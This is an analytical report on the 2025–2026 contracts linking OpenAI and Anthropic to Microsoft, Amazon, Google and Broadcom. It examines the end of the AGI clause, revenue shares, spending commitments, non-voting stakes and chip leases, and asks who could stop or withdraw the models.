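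But a stateful agent still has to call the model. At each step the runtime sends the model text and gets text back, which looks very much like a stateless call. Under the joint statement, any stateless calls resulting from the Amazon collaboration would run on Azure. A strict reading would put the agent's memory and tools on Amazon's machines and the model on Microsoft's. Yet OpenAI had announced that Amazon's Trainium chips would support the runtime, which suggests that the model would run on them.

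The two announcements are even harder to reconcile on Frontier. OpenAI told Amazon's customers that capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips would support Frontier, but told Microsoft's customers that Frontier would stay on Azure. Perhaps only parts of it were to run on Trainium. Without the contract's definition of "stateless", the companies' lawyers could have defended either reading.

Money was less of a problem for Microsoft. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that their revenue share had always covered OpenAI's earnings through other cloud companies, so Microsoft would get a cut of sales made through Amazon. But Microsoft stood to lose its position as the only cloud where businesses could get OpenAI's models.

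By March the disagreement was public. Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Microsoft might sue OpenAI and Amazon over Frontier. "We know our contract," a person familiar with Microsoft's thinking told the Financial Times. Microsoft maintained that all access to OpenAI's models had to go through Azure, according to Techzine's *Microsoft is considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon*.

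Microsoft never sued. The Information reported that Altman and Nadella personally negotiated new terms over several weeks, and that the immediate cause of the talks was OpenAI's plan to sell through AWS. The Decoder summarises this reporting in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

### The amendment of 27 April

Microsoft and OpenAI both published the result on their websites as the same five bullet points. As in October, the contract itself is secret.

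Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can give Amazon, Google or anyone else similar rights. Microsoft's ability to run the models hardly changes. On an earnings call two days later, Nadella told investors that Microsoft still had access to OpenAI's frontier models and agent products, and planned to "fully exploit it" (eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*).

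OpenAI can now serve all its products on any cloud. This makes the distinction between stateless and stateful products largely irrelevant, along with the October rules about which jointly developed products had to stay on Azure.

Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner". OpenAI has to release its products on Azure before any other cloud, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" the features a product needs. Taken literally, OpenAI can skip Azure only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support those features. If Microsoft could support them but chose not to, OpenAI would apparently still have to wait. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) takes the phrase to mean "unable or unwilling", which makes more commercial sense and is probably what the companies meant. Microsoft and OpenAI didn't publish how long Azure's head start lasts.

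Revenue-sharing payments now go only from OpenAI to Microsoft. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20 percent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, according to The Information, but no longer has to. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* gives that percentage as 20.

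The companies didn't disclose the cap. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts it at $38 billion, which is unrelated to the $38 billion AWS purchase. If the percentage applies to all of OpenAI's revenue and the count began with the amendment, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. At its pace in the first quarter of 2026, when it took in $5.7 billion, its revenue would total about $108 billion by the end of 2030, so the cap will matter only if that revenue grows substantially.

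The fifth point is that Microsoft remains a major shareholder. The companies left out much of what they had announced in October, including OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. That promise presumably survived, since they called the new deal an amendment. Foley reported that even before the change, OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion. Microsoft would put much of those orders at risk if it cut off OpenAI's computing.

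One day after the amendment, OpenAI (2026) put its models on Bedrock, including GPT-5.5, its best at the time. It also added its coding agent, Codex, and a service called Managed Agents. Managed Agents was probably February's stateful runtime under a new name, since both store an agent's context and work with the same Amazon tools. The models, Codex and Managed Agents all began in limited preview.

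AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) states that inference for Managed Agents runs entirely on Bedrock. When the models and Codex later left preview, AWS promised in *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* that inference would stay in the region the customer had chosen. Amazon had therefore gone from renting machines to OpenAI to running OpenAI's models itself, as Microsoft had done for years.

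The table compares the published terms just before and just after the amendment.

| Company | Under the October 2025 terms | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Exclusive licence until AGI, and a licence to models and products through 2032; only host for the stateless API; share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI | Non-exclusive licence through 2032; products ship first on Azure, with an exception; capped share of revenue through 2030 |
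| Amazon | Could rent computers to OpenAI, distribute Frontier and host the stateful runtime | Can also run OpenAI's frontier models as a Bedrock service |
| OpenAI | Could run ChatGPT anywhere, but the API only on Azure, with an exception for US national security; could end exclusivity and the revenue share through a verified AGI declaration | Can sell every product on any cloud; can't end the revenue share by reaching AGI |

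### Whether the AGI clause is really gone

The announcement of 27 April never mentions AGI, although two months earlier the companies had confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. Commentators inferred from the words "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" that the clause had ended. Willison added the caveat "As far as I can tell" and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. Foley and The Decoder treated it as settled. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have confirmed it publicly.

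The inference is sound for the revenue share, because the phrase applies to those payments and would make little sense if AGI still affected them. No inference is needed for the two kinds of exclusivity, which were to last until AGI but have already ended.

However, the phrase doesn't cover three other October terms that depended on AGI: Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, the computing limit on Microsoft's own AGI work, and the "safety guardrails" for post-AGI models. The April announcement mentions none of these. If the companies left them unchanged, the contract still needs a definition of AGI and the expert panel to apply it.

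Microsoft and OpenAI more likely removed or rewrote those terms too. They described the amendment as a way to "simplify" the partnership, and keeping a panel just to decide when some research rights expire would be cumbersome. But the public evidence shows only that AGI no longer affects who can sell OpenAI's models or how long OpenAI pays Microsoft.

### What the change gave up

OpenAI arguably lost something valuable. Since 2019, its contract with Microsoft had allowed for the possibility that an extremely capable system might need different treatment from an ordinary product, but the terms published in April 2026 do not. If OpenAI released a model in 2030 that could do most of a biologist's work without help, the 2019 clause would have let its board declare the model to be AGI and refuse to give Microsoft a copy, so OpenAI could have withdrawn it alone. The current licence would let Microsoft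 run the model through 2032.

Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine about the original idea, in which OpenAI's non-profit board pays the investors their capped return, tells them "bye" and goes back to running the company for humanity. The October 2025 restructuring had already made that outcome impossible by turning the capped claims into ordinary shares.

The same is true of the biology example. In October, six months before the clause disappeared, Microsoft gained the right to models made after AGI. The remaining trigger would in some ways have worked against caution. If the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI could have sold its API through more cloud companies, so its most capable models would probably have ended up on more companies' servers. Microsoft could also have used as much computing as it liked to build its own AGI from OpenAI's technology.

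The panel might still have been useful as an outside check, because OpenAI had a financial reason to ask for its verdict, and independent experts would then have had to look closely at what the lab's best system could do. Based on the first-quarter figures, a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI about $1.1 billion a quarter in payments to Microsoft. It might also have brought in $35 billion from Amazon, if The Information was right about the milestone and the two contracts used similar tests.

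Those sums are also the main reason to doubt that the clause protected anyone. OpenAI stood to gain from a finding that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft stood to lose, regardless of the system's risks. The definition was secret, and both chief executives had already dismissed AGI as a milestone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when the time came. As with earlier versions of the clause, a model could also have been dangerous without counting as AGI.

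Based on the published terms, the second argument is stronger. By April 2026 the clause mostly determined who got paid and who could sell the models, and the companies lost little protection by removing those parts. The exception is the guardrails, which were the only published term that attached safety conditions to Microsoft's use of the most capable models. If the companies removed those too, no public term has replaced them.

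A lab can get such conditions into a cloud agreement without defining AGI. Anthropic required AWS to retain and review prompts to its most capable models, and named the models the rule covered. OpenAI could have asked Microsoft and Amazon to withdraw a particular model within hours of a safety warning. It may have done so, but neither company has published such a term.

### From the summer to December 2026

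OpenAI's plan to go public offered the best chance of seeing more of the contracts. The company was valued at $852 billion when it filed its confidential draft prospectus, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. But in September Altman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Barmann described the decision as a pause in OpenAI's plans and linked it to growing public alarm about AI (2026, *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*).

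As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not published a prospectus, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had announced another change to their agreement. Even a published prospectus might not show what happened to the guardrails or the research rights, because OpenAI could ask to redact those terms, as Amazon did with the milestone in its own filing.

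## Amazon and Anthropic

Anthropic had to publish part of its deal with Amazon to go public in November 2026. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, rents it computers for training and running Claude, and sells Claude to its own cloud customers through Bedrock. In return, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036. Amazon's shares carry no votes, so any say it has over which models Anthropic releases must come from somewhere else.

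### What Anthropic had to publish

Before a company can sell shares to the US public, it must file a registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The S-1 contains a prospectus for investors, the company's accounts and copies of some of its contracts. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so it is better evidence than a press release, though the SEC doesn't vouch for its accuracy. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. On 18 November the SEC let the registration take effect and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). It announced two days later that the sale had closed.

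*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) sorts the S-1's 33 exhibits by type. Five are financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom. Fourteen are other important contracts, including office leases, pay plans, a bank credit agreement and a lease of chips. AWS's cloud computing contract isn't on the list. The filed Amazon agreements therefore show how Amazon's money reaches Anthropic, but the prospectus only summarizes the cloud terms. US rules let a company leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless it depends on them substantially, which may be why Anthropic didn't file this one.

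The filed agreements have large gaps too. Anthropic replaced the missing passages with three asterisks, citing an SEC rule that lets a company withhold details it keeps confidential and considers immaterial. It withheld the amounts of computing capacity that trigger Amazon's next payments and several of the prices at which investors' loans convert into shares. Amazon's conversion prices still became public on 17 November. They are about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

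### How Amazon's money reached Anthropic

Amazon first invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, according to Kando, a database of investment deals. It had invested a total of $4 billion by the time the CMA examined the partnership in 2024, and later that year it agreed to invest another $4 billion. In exchange, Anthropic made AWS its primary training partner and agreed to train its models on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon did not get a board seat, according to *AI Power Couple Recommits*, published at the time by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

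All $8 billion took the form of convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares at a price fixed in advance. Amazon fixed its two conversion prices early. If a share were worth $83, each dollar Amazon lent at the higher conversion price would become about $16 of stock, and each dollar lent at the lower price would become about $40.

In April 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest another $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later. This time it bought non-voting preferred shares, at a $350 billion valuation. Other investors had invested at a valuation of $380 billion in February and were by then offering to invest at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon probably got the lower price because it was also offering computing capacity that Anthropic badly needed.

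Amazon's accounts show a further $5 billion of preferred shares before the end of June, which left $15 billion of the promised $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The total invested was then $18 billion. (The figure of about $8 billion, which Fortune (2026) and others were still quoting that month, covers only the notes.)

| When | Sum | What Amazon received | What came with it |
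|---|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | $4 billion | Convertible notes | AWS became Anthropic's primary cloud |
| Agreed in 2024, paid by the end of 2025 | $4 billion | Convertible notes | AWS became the primary training partner; Anthropic would train on Trainium |
| April 2026 | $5 billion | Non-voting preferred shares | Anthropic's ten-year spending commitment |
| By June 2026 | $5 billion | Non-voting preferred shares | Counted towards the $20 billion Amazon had promised |
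| Still to come | Up to $15 billion | Non-voting shares, or interest-free notes for anything above the ownership cap | Milestones for computing capacity |

Anthropic can draw the last $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as it meets capacity milestones under its commercial agreements with Amazon (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The milestones concern how much computing is in place, not which models Anthropic releases, but they could still affect a decision about safety. If Anthropic slowed its expansion because it was worried about its next model, it might miss a milestone and lose access to $5 billion. Amazon may also have some influence over when the milestones are met, since it builds the data centres.

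The threat of losing that money is weaker than it was in April. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then raised roughly $92 billion before fees by selling about 1.1 billion new shares to the public at $83 each.

### Shares without votes

Amazon's Class N shares in Anthropic carry no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Delaware law, for example, lets shareholders vote on some changes to the terms of their own shares. Anthropic created Class N shares mainly for strategic business partners, and they pay the same as ordinary Class A shares. If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become voting shares.

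Amazon could try to buy Class A shares on the stock market, but that wouldn't give it much control either. Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, separately fills most of the board's seats. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left this structure in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Whether the founders or the trust have the final say, Amazon doesn't choose Anthropic's management.

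The agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent. According to Zinner, $6.2 billion of Amazon's older notes hadn't converted by the October filing because the new shares would have put Amazon over the cap. But Technopolis News reported three weeks later that Amazon would own 14.7 percent after the public offering, and 23.8 percent if it converted all its notes.

The mismatch has two likely explanations. Amazon can waive the cap and may have waived part of it. Or the contract may measure the 12 percent against a larger total that includes shares Anthropic hasn't issued yet. Adding the shares that Amazon's own notes would convert into lowers 14.7 percent to about 13 percent, so other unissued shares, such as employee awards, would have to account for the rest.

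The cap on Amazon's stake gives Anthropic little protection because Amazon can lift it by itself. It may have been included for Amazon's benefit, since a bigger stake can attract competition regulators and bring different accounting rules. Amazon's lack of votes does far more to keep it out of decisions, because non-voting shares would not help it elect directors whether it held 12 percent of the company or 23.8 percent.

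Amazon's non-voting shares also make its stake less visible in Anthropic's prospectus. The sections on principal shareholders and related-party dealings both use definitions based on voting securities. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Amazon therefore falls outside both, even though Amazon values its position at $238.7 billion.

Amazon's right to be informed is less clear. The consultation rights that the CMA described in 2024 may have ended with the listing or may continue in some form. The exhibits include an investors' rights agreement, which usually sets out a shareholder's access to financial information. As a supplier, Amazon would in any case know how much AWS capacity Anthropic is using and how well Claude sells on Bedrock.

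### The $110 billion commitment

Anthropic said in announcing the April agreement that it would spend "more than $100 billion" over ten years for up to five gigawatts of new capacity. The prospectus gives a more exact minimum of $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, which Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

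Anthropic can't cancel simply because it needs less computing than it expected. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists one way out in the 2 November amendment, which applies if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it. The 10 November amendment kept that exit, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

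These summaries describe how Anthropic may leave the contract, but not when Amazon may end it, how long the period for repairing a breach lasts, or whether Amazon may suspend Anthropic's service during that period. Cloud contracts commonly allow suspension for unpaid bills or a security threat, so this one probably does too. Whether a dangerous model would count as a security threat would depend on the clause's wording.

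The one known exit discourages Amazon from cutting Anthropic off without good reason. If AWS suspended service without the right to and refused to restore it, Anthropic could presumably treat that as a material breach and leave, which would cost Amazon an average of $11 billion a year. By Sean's calculation, the whole commitment equals about 19 percent of the orders AWS had on its books in September.

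The minimum payment could also discourage Anthropic from taking its own models offline, though the effect depends on how much it shuts down. The commitment isn't tied to any particular model, so if Anthropic withdrew one version of Claude, it could use the same machines for another version or for research and would waste little. If it shut everything down, it would still owe Amazon about $30 million a day for computing it wasn't using, assuming the payments are spread evenly.

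Even then, the lost sales would hurt more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came to about $185 million a day, and much of it comes from customers who can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If the company shut down for a month, it might lose many of them and would still have to pay AWS.

### Landlord and seller

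Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and also sells access to Claude, and cutting off one wouldn't necessarily affect the other. Anthropic itself operates the machines Amazon supplies. In April it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, many of them presumably in Project Rainier, a huge cluster the two companies built together. Amazon offers Claude through Bedrock, where AWS runs its own copy for more than 100,000 customers. Some of the new capacity from the April deal will go to Bedrock.

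If AWS stopped renting machines to Anthropic, Anthropic would lose a large part of its research capacity and some of the computers that run its own products. Claude could still run on Bedrock, at least technically. If AWS instead removed Claude from Bedrock, Anthropic would keep its machines but lose a sales channel.

Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11 percent in 2023. The figure covers all the cloud companies, so Amazon's part is smaller. Anthropic pays each of them a fee on these sales (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If Claude left AWS, some customers would follow it to Anthropic's own API or another cloud. Others would stay with AWS because their billing and security approvals are already there, and since April AWS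 has been able to offer them OpenAI's models instead.

An unusual term in the old notes connects Amazon's investment with its commercial role. When the notes fall due, Amazon can take repayment in cash or keep money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements, which probably includes what AWS collects from selling Claude. Amazon would normally have no reason to seek repayment of $6.2 billion, because the notes convert into shares and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion in September. If Anthropic's shares had collapsed by the due date, though, Amazon could withhold up to $6.2 billion of Anthropic's income just when the lab most needed cash.

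### What it would cost to leave Trainium

Anthropic couldn't take its Trainium chips to another host. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* describes the April deal as locking Anthropic into Trainium through its fourth generation. Anthropic's announcement partly supports this. The commitment covers Trainium2 to Trainium4 and Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors, and Anthropic has an option to buy later generations.

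The weights are easy to move to a new chip, but adapting the software around them takes much more work. Engineers have to rewrite the arithmetic routines for the new chip and divide the model differently to suit its memory and network. They then have to check that the model's answers haven't got worse and tune the system until it is fast enough to be affordable. A lab that had used only Trainium might need many months for this.

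Anthropic told investors that it runs its work on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and manages them "as a single, fungible pool". If that is accurate, it has already done most of the software work needed to stop using any one of them. The claim calls for some caution because Anthropic was selling shares and wanted to look flexible. Training would also be harder to move than serving, because a run half finished on Trainium would be awkward to continue on other chips.

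The larger obstacle is finding capacity to do the work of a million chips when Anthropic's other hosts have little to spare. Anthropic would also pay twice, unless Amazon had broken the contract. If it moved $11 billion of work a year from AWS to another company at the same price, its total bill would be about $22 billion. The spending commitment therefore probably makes it harder for Anthropic to leave AWS than the chips do.

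A sudden cut-off by AWS would probably not take Claude offline everywhere. Anthropic could switch chips at its other hosts from research to serving customers, which would slow work on the next model. Users might see lower usage limits and slower answers.

### Does Amazon's money buy a say?

Amazon's clearest apparent influence on what Anthropic deployed came through its chief executive, Andy Jassy, rather than its shares or contracts. In June 2026, he was among several technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials about the security of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same week that the US government restricted both models. This account comes from a Reuters report based on one unnamed source, which The Straits Times published as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Amazon didn't immediately comment.

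The report doesn't establish that Jassy's warning led to the order. According to Anthropic, the government believed that someone had found a way around a safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

If Jassy's warning did contribute, Amazon helped bring about something it couldn't have done alone, because if AWS had taken Fable 5 off Bedrock, the model would have stayed available in Anthropic's own products. A company with a contractual veto over Anthropic's releases would have had less need to approach the government. But the warning is only weak evidence that Amazon had no veto, because Jassy may have thought the government should handle the risk anyway.

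The known instructions about Bedrock went from Anthropic to AWS, both about retaining prompts and about withdrawing the two models in June. That doesn't fit the idea that Amazon, which has $18 billion invested in Anthropic, was directing Anthropic's releases.

Amazon's position as a supplier probably gives it more influence than its shares do. It could hint that the next batch of chips might arrive late, or that another lab's model might get a better place in Bedrock's catalogue. Anthropic's executives would have to take even an unwritten hint seriously, though it would worry them less now that Anthropic has become richer and found more hosts since 2024. Hinting at this would also put Amazon's own $238.7 billion at some risk.

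If Anthropic found a serious danger in a profitable model and wanted to withdraw it, Amazon could object but couldn't outvote the founders or remove a director. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, so a fall in the value of Amazon's stake wouldn't automatically prevent the withdrawal. Anthropic could close its own services at once, but it would have to ask AWS to withdraw the copy on Bedrock, as it did in June. A government order backed that request, and no published term shows whether AWS would have to comply with a request based only on Anthropic's judgement.

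## Google and Anthropic

Google, like Amazon, rents computers to Anthropic, owns shares in it and runs Claude for its own cloud customers. It also designs the tensor processing unit (TPU), one of the AI chips that Claude runs on. In 2026 Anthropic agreed with the chip company Broadcom to lease TPUs and run them in data centres outside Google's cloud. How much control this gives Anthropic depends on who can take the chips back and what Anthropic still needs from Google once it has them.

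### Google's investments

Google's financing agreements with Anthropic date from 2023 and 2024, and by the FTC's count Google had invested about $2.55 billion. In June 2026 Fortune reported, citing court documents, that Google held roughly 14 percent of Anthropic. That stake was worth about $135 billion at Anthropic's $965 billion valuation.

The prospectus limits Google's stake in Anthropic to 14.99 percent but lets Google waive the limit, according to Zinner, so the cap is no more binding than Amazon's. Fortune, however, described the stake as "hard-capped" at 15 percent. Technopolis News reported in November that Amazon and Google together would own nearly 30 percent after the public offering. It put Amazon's stake at 14.7 percent, so Google's must be close to the cap.

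Google promised far more money in spring 2026. Fortune reports a total of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner reads the prospectus as showing a smaller total, with Google buying about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March and Anthropic able to request up to $20 billion more until December 2030. The figures may count different parts of the same package.

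Anthropic withheld the revenue targets from its filing. They apply to sales over the previous twelve months, and Anthropic told investors that it has historically exceeded them. Some of the money also depends on conditions in Anthropic's computing agreements with third parties. Anthropic had drawn none of it by the end of June. Google may defer the part linked to revenue, but this gives it no say over Anthropic's models.

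Like Amazon's milestones, the targets could still make a safety decision more expensive, because withdrawing a model might reduce sales enough to let Google withhold money. But a short interruption would have less effect because the targets measure sales over twelve months. At the third-quarter rate, shutting down everything for a month would cost Anthropic about $5.5 billion in revenue, and withdrawing one model would cost much less. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

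EconoTimes reported that Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of Class N shares at the public offering price. At $83 each, that is about 120 million shares. Any purchase would reduce the financing that Anthropic could still request. The October prospectus described the option but did not record a purchase. Because Class N shares carry almost no votes, using the option would give Google a larger economic stake in Anthropic but little additional formal power.

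### The commitment to Google Cloud

Anthropic and Google signed a hosting agreement in March 2026 and amended it through October. The first public version of the prospectus gave Anthropic's minimum spending as about $114.5 billion. A week later, the amended version raised this to $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. Sean calculates that this averages about $16.5 billion a year, about 50% more than the Amazon commitment.

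As in the Amazon contract, Anthropic must pay any shortfall and can leave only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to Zinner. The published summaries don't describe an equivalent right for Google to leave, and they don't cover suspension.

On top of the minimum, Anthropic expects to pay between $125 billion and $150 billion for TPU computing delivered from 2028 to 2031. Google is one of several suppliers. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments because the final amount depends on prices, the capacity delivered and whether certain conditions are met. An earlier press report put the Google Cloud commitment at $200 billion over five years, but Zinner found nothing in the filing to show whether that figure covered the same agreements.

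Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it would get "multiple gigawatts" of new TPU capacity through Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027. By late May it said the agreements covered five gigawatts. Broadcom told its investors that 3.5 gigawatts would come through Broadcom, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. A large part of Anthropic's future TPU capacity may therefore sit outside Google's cloud.

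### Who owns the leased chips, and where they stand

Google owns the TPU's architecture and the software that runs on it. Broadcom turns that architecture into a manufacturable chip, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, as Tom's Hardware explains. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, an average of about $25 billion a year, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published before the prospectus became public.

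In the financing deals announced so far, a separate company created to hold the chips owns them. Broadcom looks like the owner in the filed agreement because an Anthropic subsidiary owes it quarterly fees under an equipment lease.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the earlier of these deals works. A company called AI XPV Platform borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages. It uses the money to buy racks of TPUs, which will together draw more than a gigawatt of power, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors, who can recover money from the racks if Anthropic stops paying. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. When Apollo (2026) announced the platform with Broadcom and Blackstone, Blackstone said its credit and insurance business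 was providing some of the financing.

*Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new vehicle that will spend far more than the first. It will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. How the two vehicles fit with the $125.2 billion lease is unclear. Broadcom might transfer its place as lessor to them, or they might cover only part of the equipment. Either way, Anthropic gets to use the chips without owning them.

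Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic leases chips directly and puts them in dedicated buildings that other companies operate on its behalf, an approach Anthropic calls "Anthropic Direct". The first such building opened in 2026. Anthropic's filing names Fluidstack, a data-centre company, as a provider of both development and operations.

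Epoch AI identified five sites where Fluidstack is renting buildings for Anthropic, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. At Lake Mariner, one of the five, the developer TeraWulf is responsible for finishing the buildings, and its project companies own them. Fluidstack rents them for an initial ten years. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for help installing and running the equipment.

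So a rack at Lake Mariner could belong to AI XPV Platform, stand in a TeraWulf building and depend on Fluidstack's technicians to replace broken parts, while Anthropic decides which model runs on it. As the lessee, Anthropic would have the legal right to use the rack. The people with keys to the room would mostly work for someone else. (This combines the separate equipment and building deals, and no published document traces a particular rack through both.)

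Anthropic sometimes rents directly rather than through Fluidstack. Cape Fear Advisors notes that TeraWulf has also disclosed a 20-year lease, worth about $19 billion, with Anthropic as the tenant at Hawesville, Kentucky.

### Paying the rent with notes

Under a separate agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can cover some or all of each quarterly rent payment by giving Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later. The notes can total up to $42 billion. According to Rijo, Anthropic never receives cash under this agreement and can use the notes only for rent on the leased equipment.

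The notes, which can convert into Anthropic shares, could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease. Broadcom can name a financing partner to take part. Anthropic told investors it didn't expect to sell any notes before its public offering, which closed in November.

A note normally carries 9 percent annual interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues it during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". The interest compounds quarterly. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9 percent or $1.90 billion at 13 percent. Because the higher rate depends on when a note is issued, notes issued before a Breach Period would probably keep their original rate.

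The 13 percent rate is a fairly mild financial penalty for a company with as much cash as Anthropic has. It doesn't by itself give Broadcom the right to disconnect any chips.

### What happens after a default

The most serious consequences follow what KSL describes as "certain payment or performance defaults". Missing the rent would be a payment default. A performance default is a failure to meet another of the contract's requirements. Equipment leases usually require the lessee to insure the equipment and keep it in good condition. None of the published descriptions lists releasing or withdrawing a dangerous model as a default.

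After such a default, a large part of the remaining rent could fall due at once, and Anthropic might no longer be able to pay it with notes. Since the agreement allows notes at 13 percent during a Breach Period, smaller breaches probably raise the rate, while more serious ones restrict the use of notes. A restricted bank account gives Broadcom some protection. Anthropic put cash into it in April 2026 and may have to add more.

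If Anthropic still didn't pay, Broadcom could take over the AI XPV Platform lease and look for another customer, or arrange for the racks to be sold to repay the debt. Broadcom has these rights because it has promised to cover some of the investors' losses, up to $29 billion according to its June quarterly report. Broadcom is giving the October vehicle similar financial support, but the announcement doesn't describe Broadcom's remedies.

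These rights aren't designed to stop a model quickly. Someone would first have to establish a default, and Anthropic would probably have time to fix it or dispute it. Removing the racks would then require access to a building that Fluidstack rents from someone else. Anthropic could delete the weights before handing over the machines and run Claude from copies elsewhere, with less capacity.

Broadcom and the investors would also have good reasons to leave the chips running. An idle rack earns nothing, and Cape Fear Advisors points out that no filing gives a resale value for used AI chips. A buyer would need a suitable building and Google's software, which narrows the market. If Anthropic could pay some of the rent, its creditors would probably prefer to renegotiate.

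### Does a lease give Anthropic more control?

Google can freeze the cloud account in which Anthropic's rented TPUs run, but it has no such account for a rack in a Fluidstack building. A lessor also normally has to leave equipment with a customer who keeps to the lease, whereas a cloud contract often lets the provider suspend service.

The table compares the two arrangements. The entries on who could stop the machines are inferred from who operates them.

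| | TPUs rented from Google Cloud | TPUs leased in the Broadcom deals |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Google, presumably | A financing company |
| Who runs the building | Google | Fluidstack, at the five known sites |
| Who chooses the model | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who could stop the machines directly | Google, by freezing the account or cutting the power | Fluidstack or the building's owner, by cutting the power or network |
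| Known remedies if Anthropic doesn't pay | Anthropic owes any shortfall against its minimum; Google's right to suspend is unpublished | Much of the rent may fall due early; Broadcom may take over the AI XPV Platform lease or have its racks sold |
| Length | Until July 2033 | Five years |

Anthropic gets this independence from Google Cloud by depending on more companies. A dispute with Fluidstack could affect several sites at once. Anthropic's commitments for power are longer than those for chips, and some of its power and data-centre arrangements last 20 years. Some planned sites will rely on their own gas-fired generators, and Anthropic will bear the fuel costs with no upper limit. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre company's power contract. But because the chips are spread over many sites, a power failure at one would not stop the machines elsewhere.

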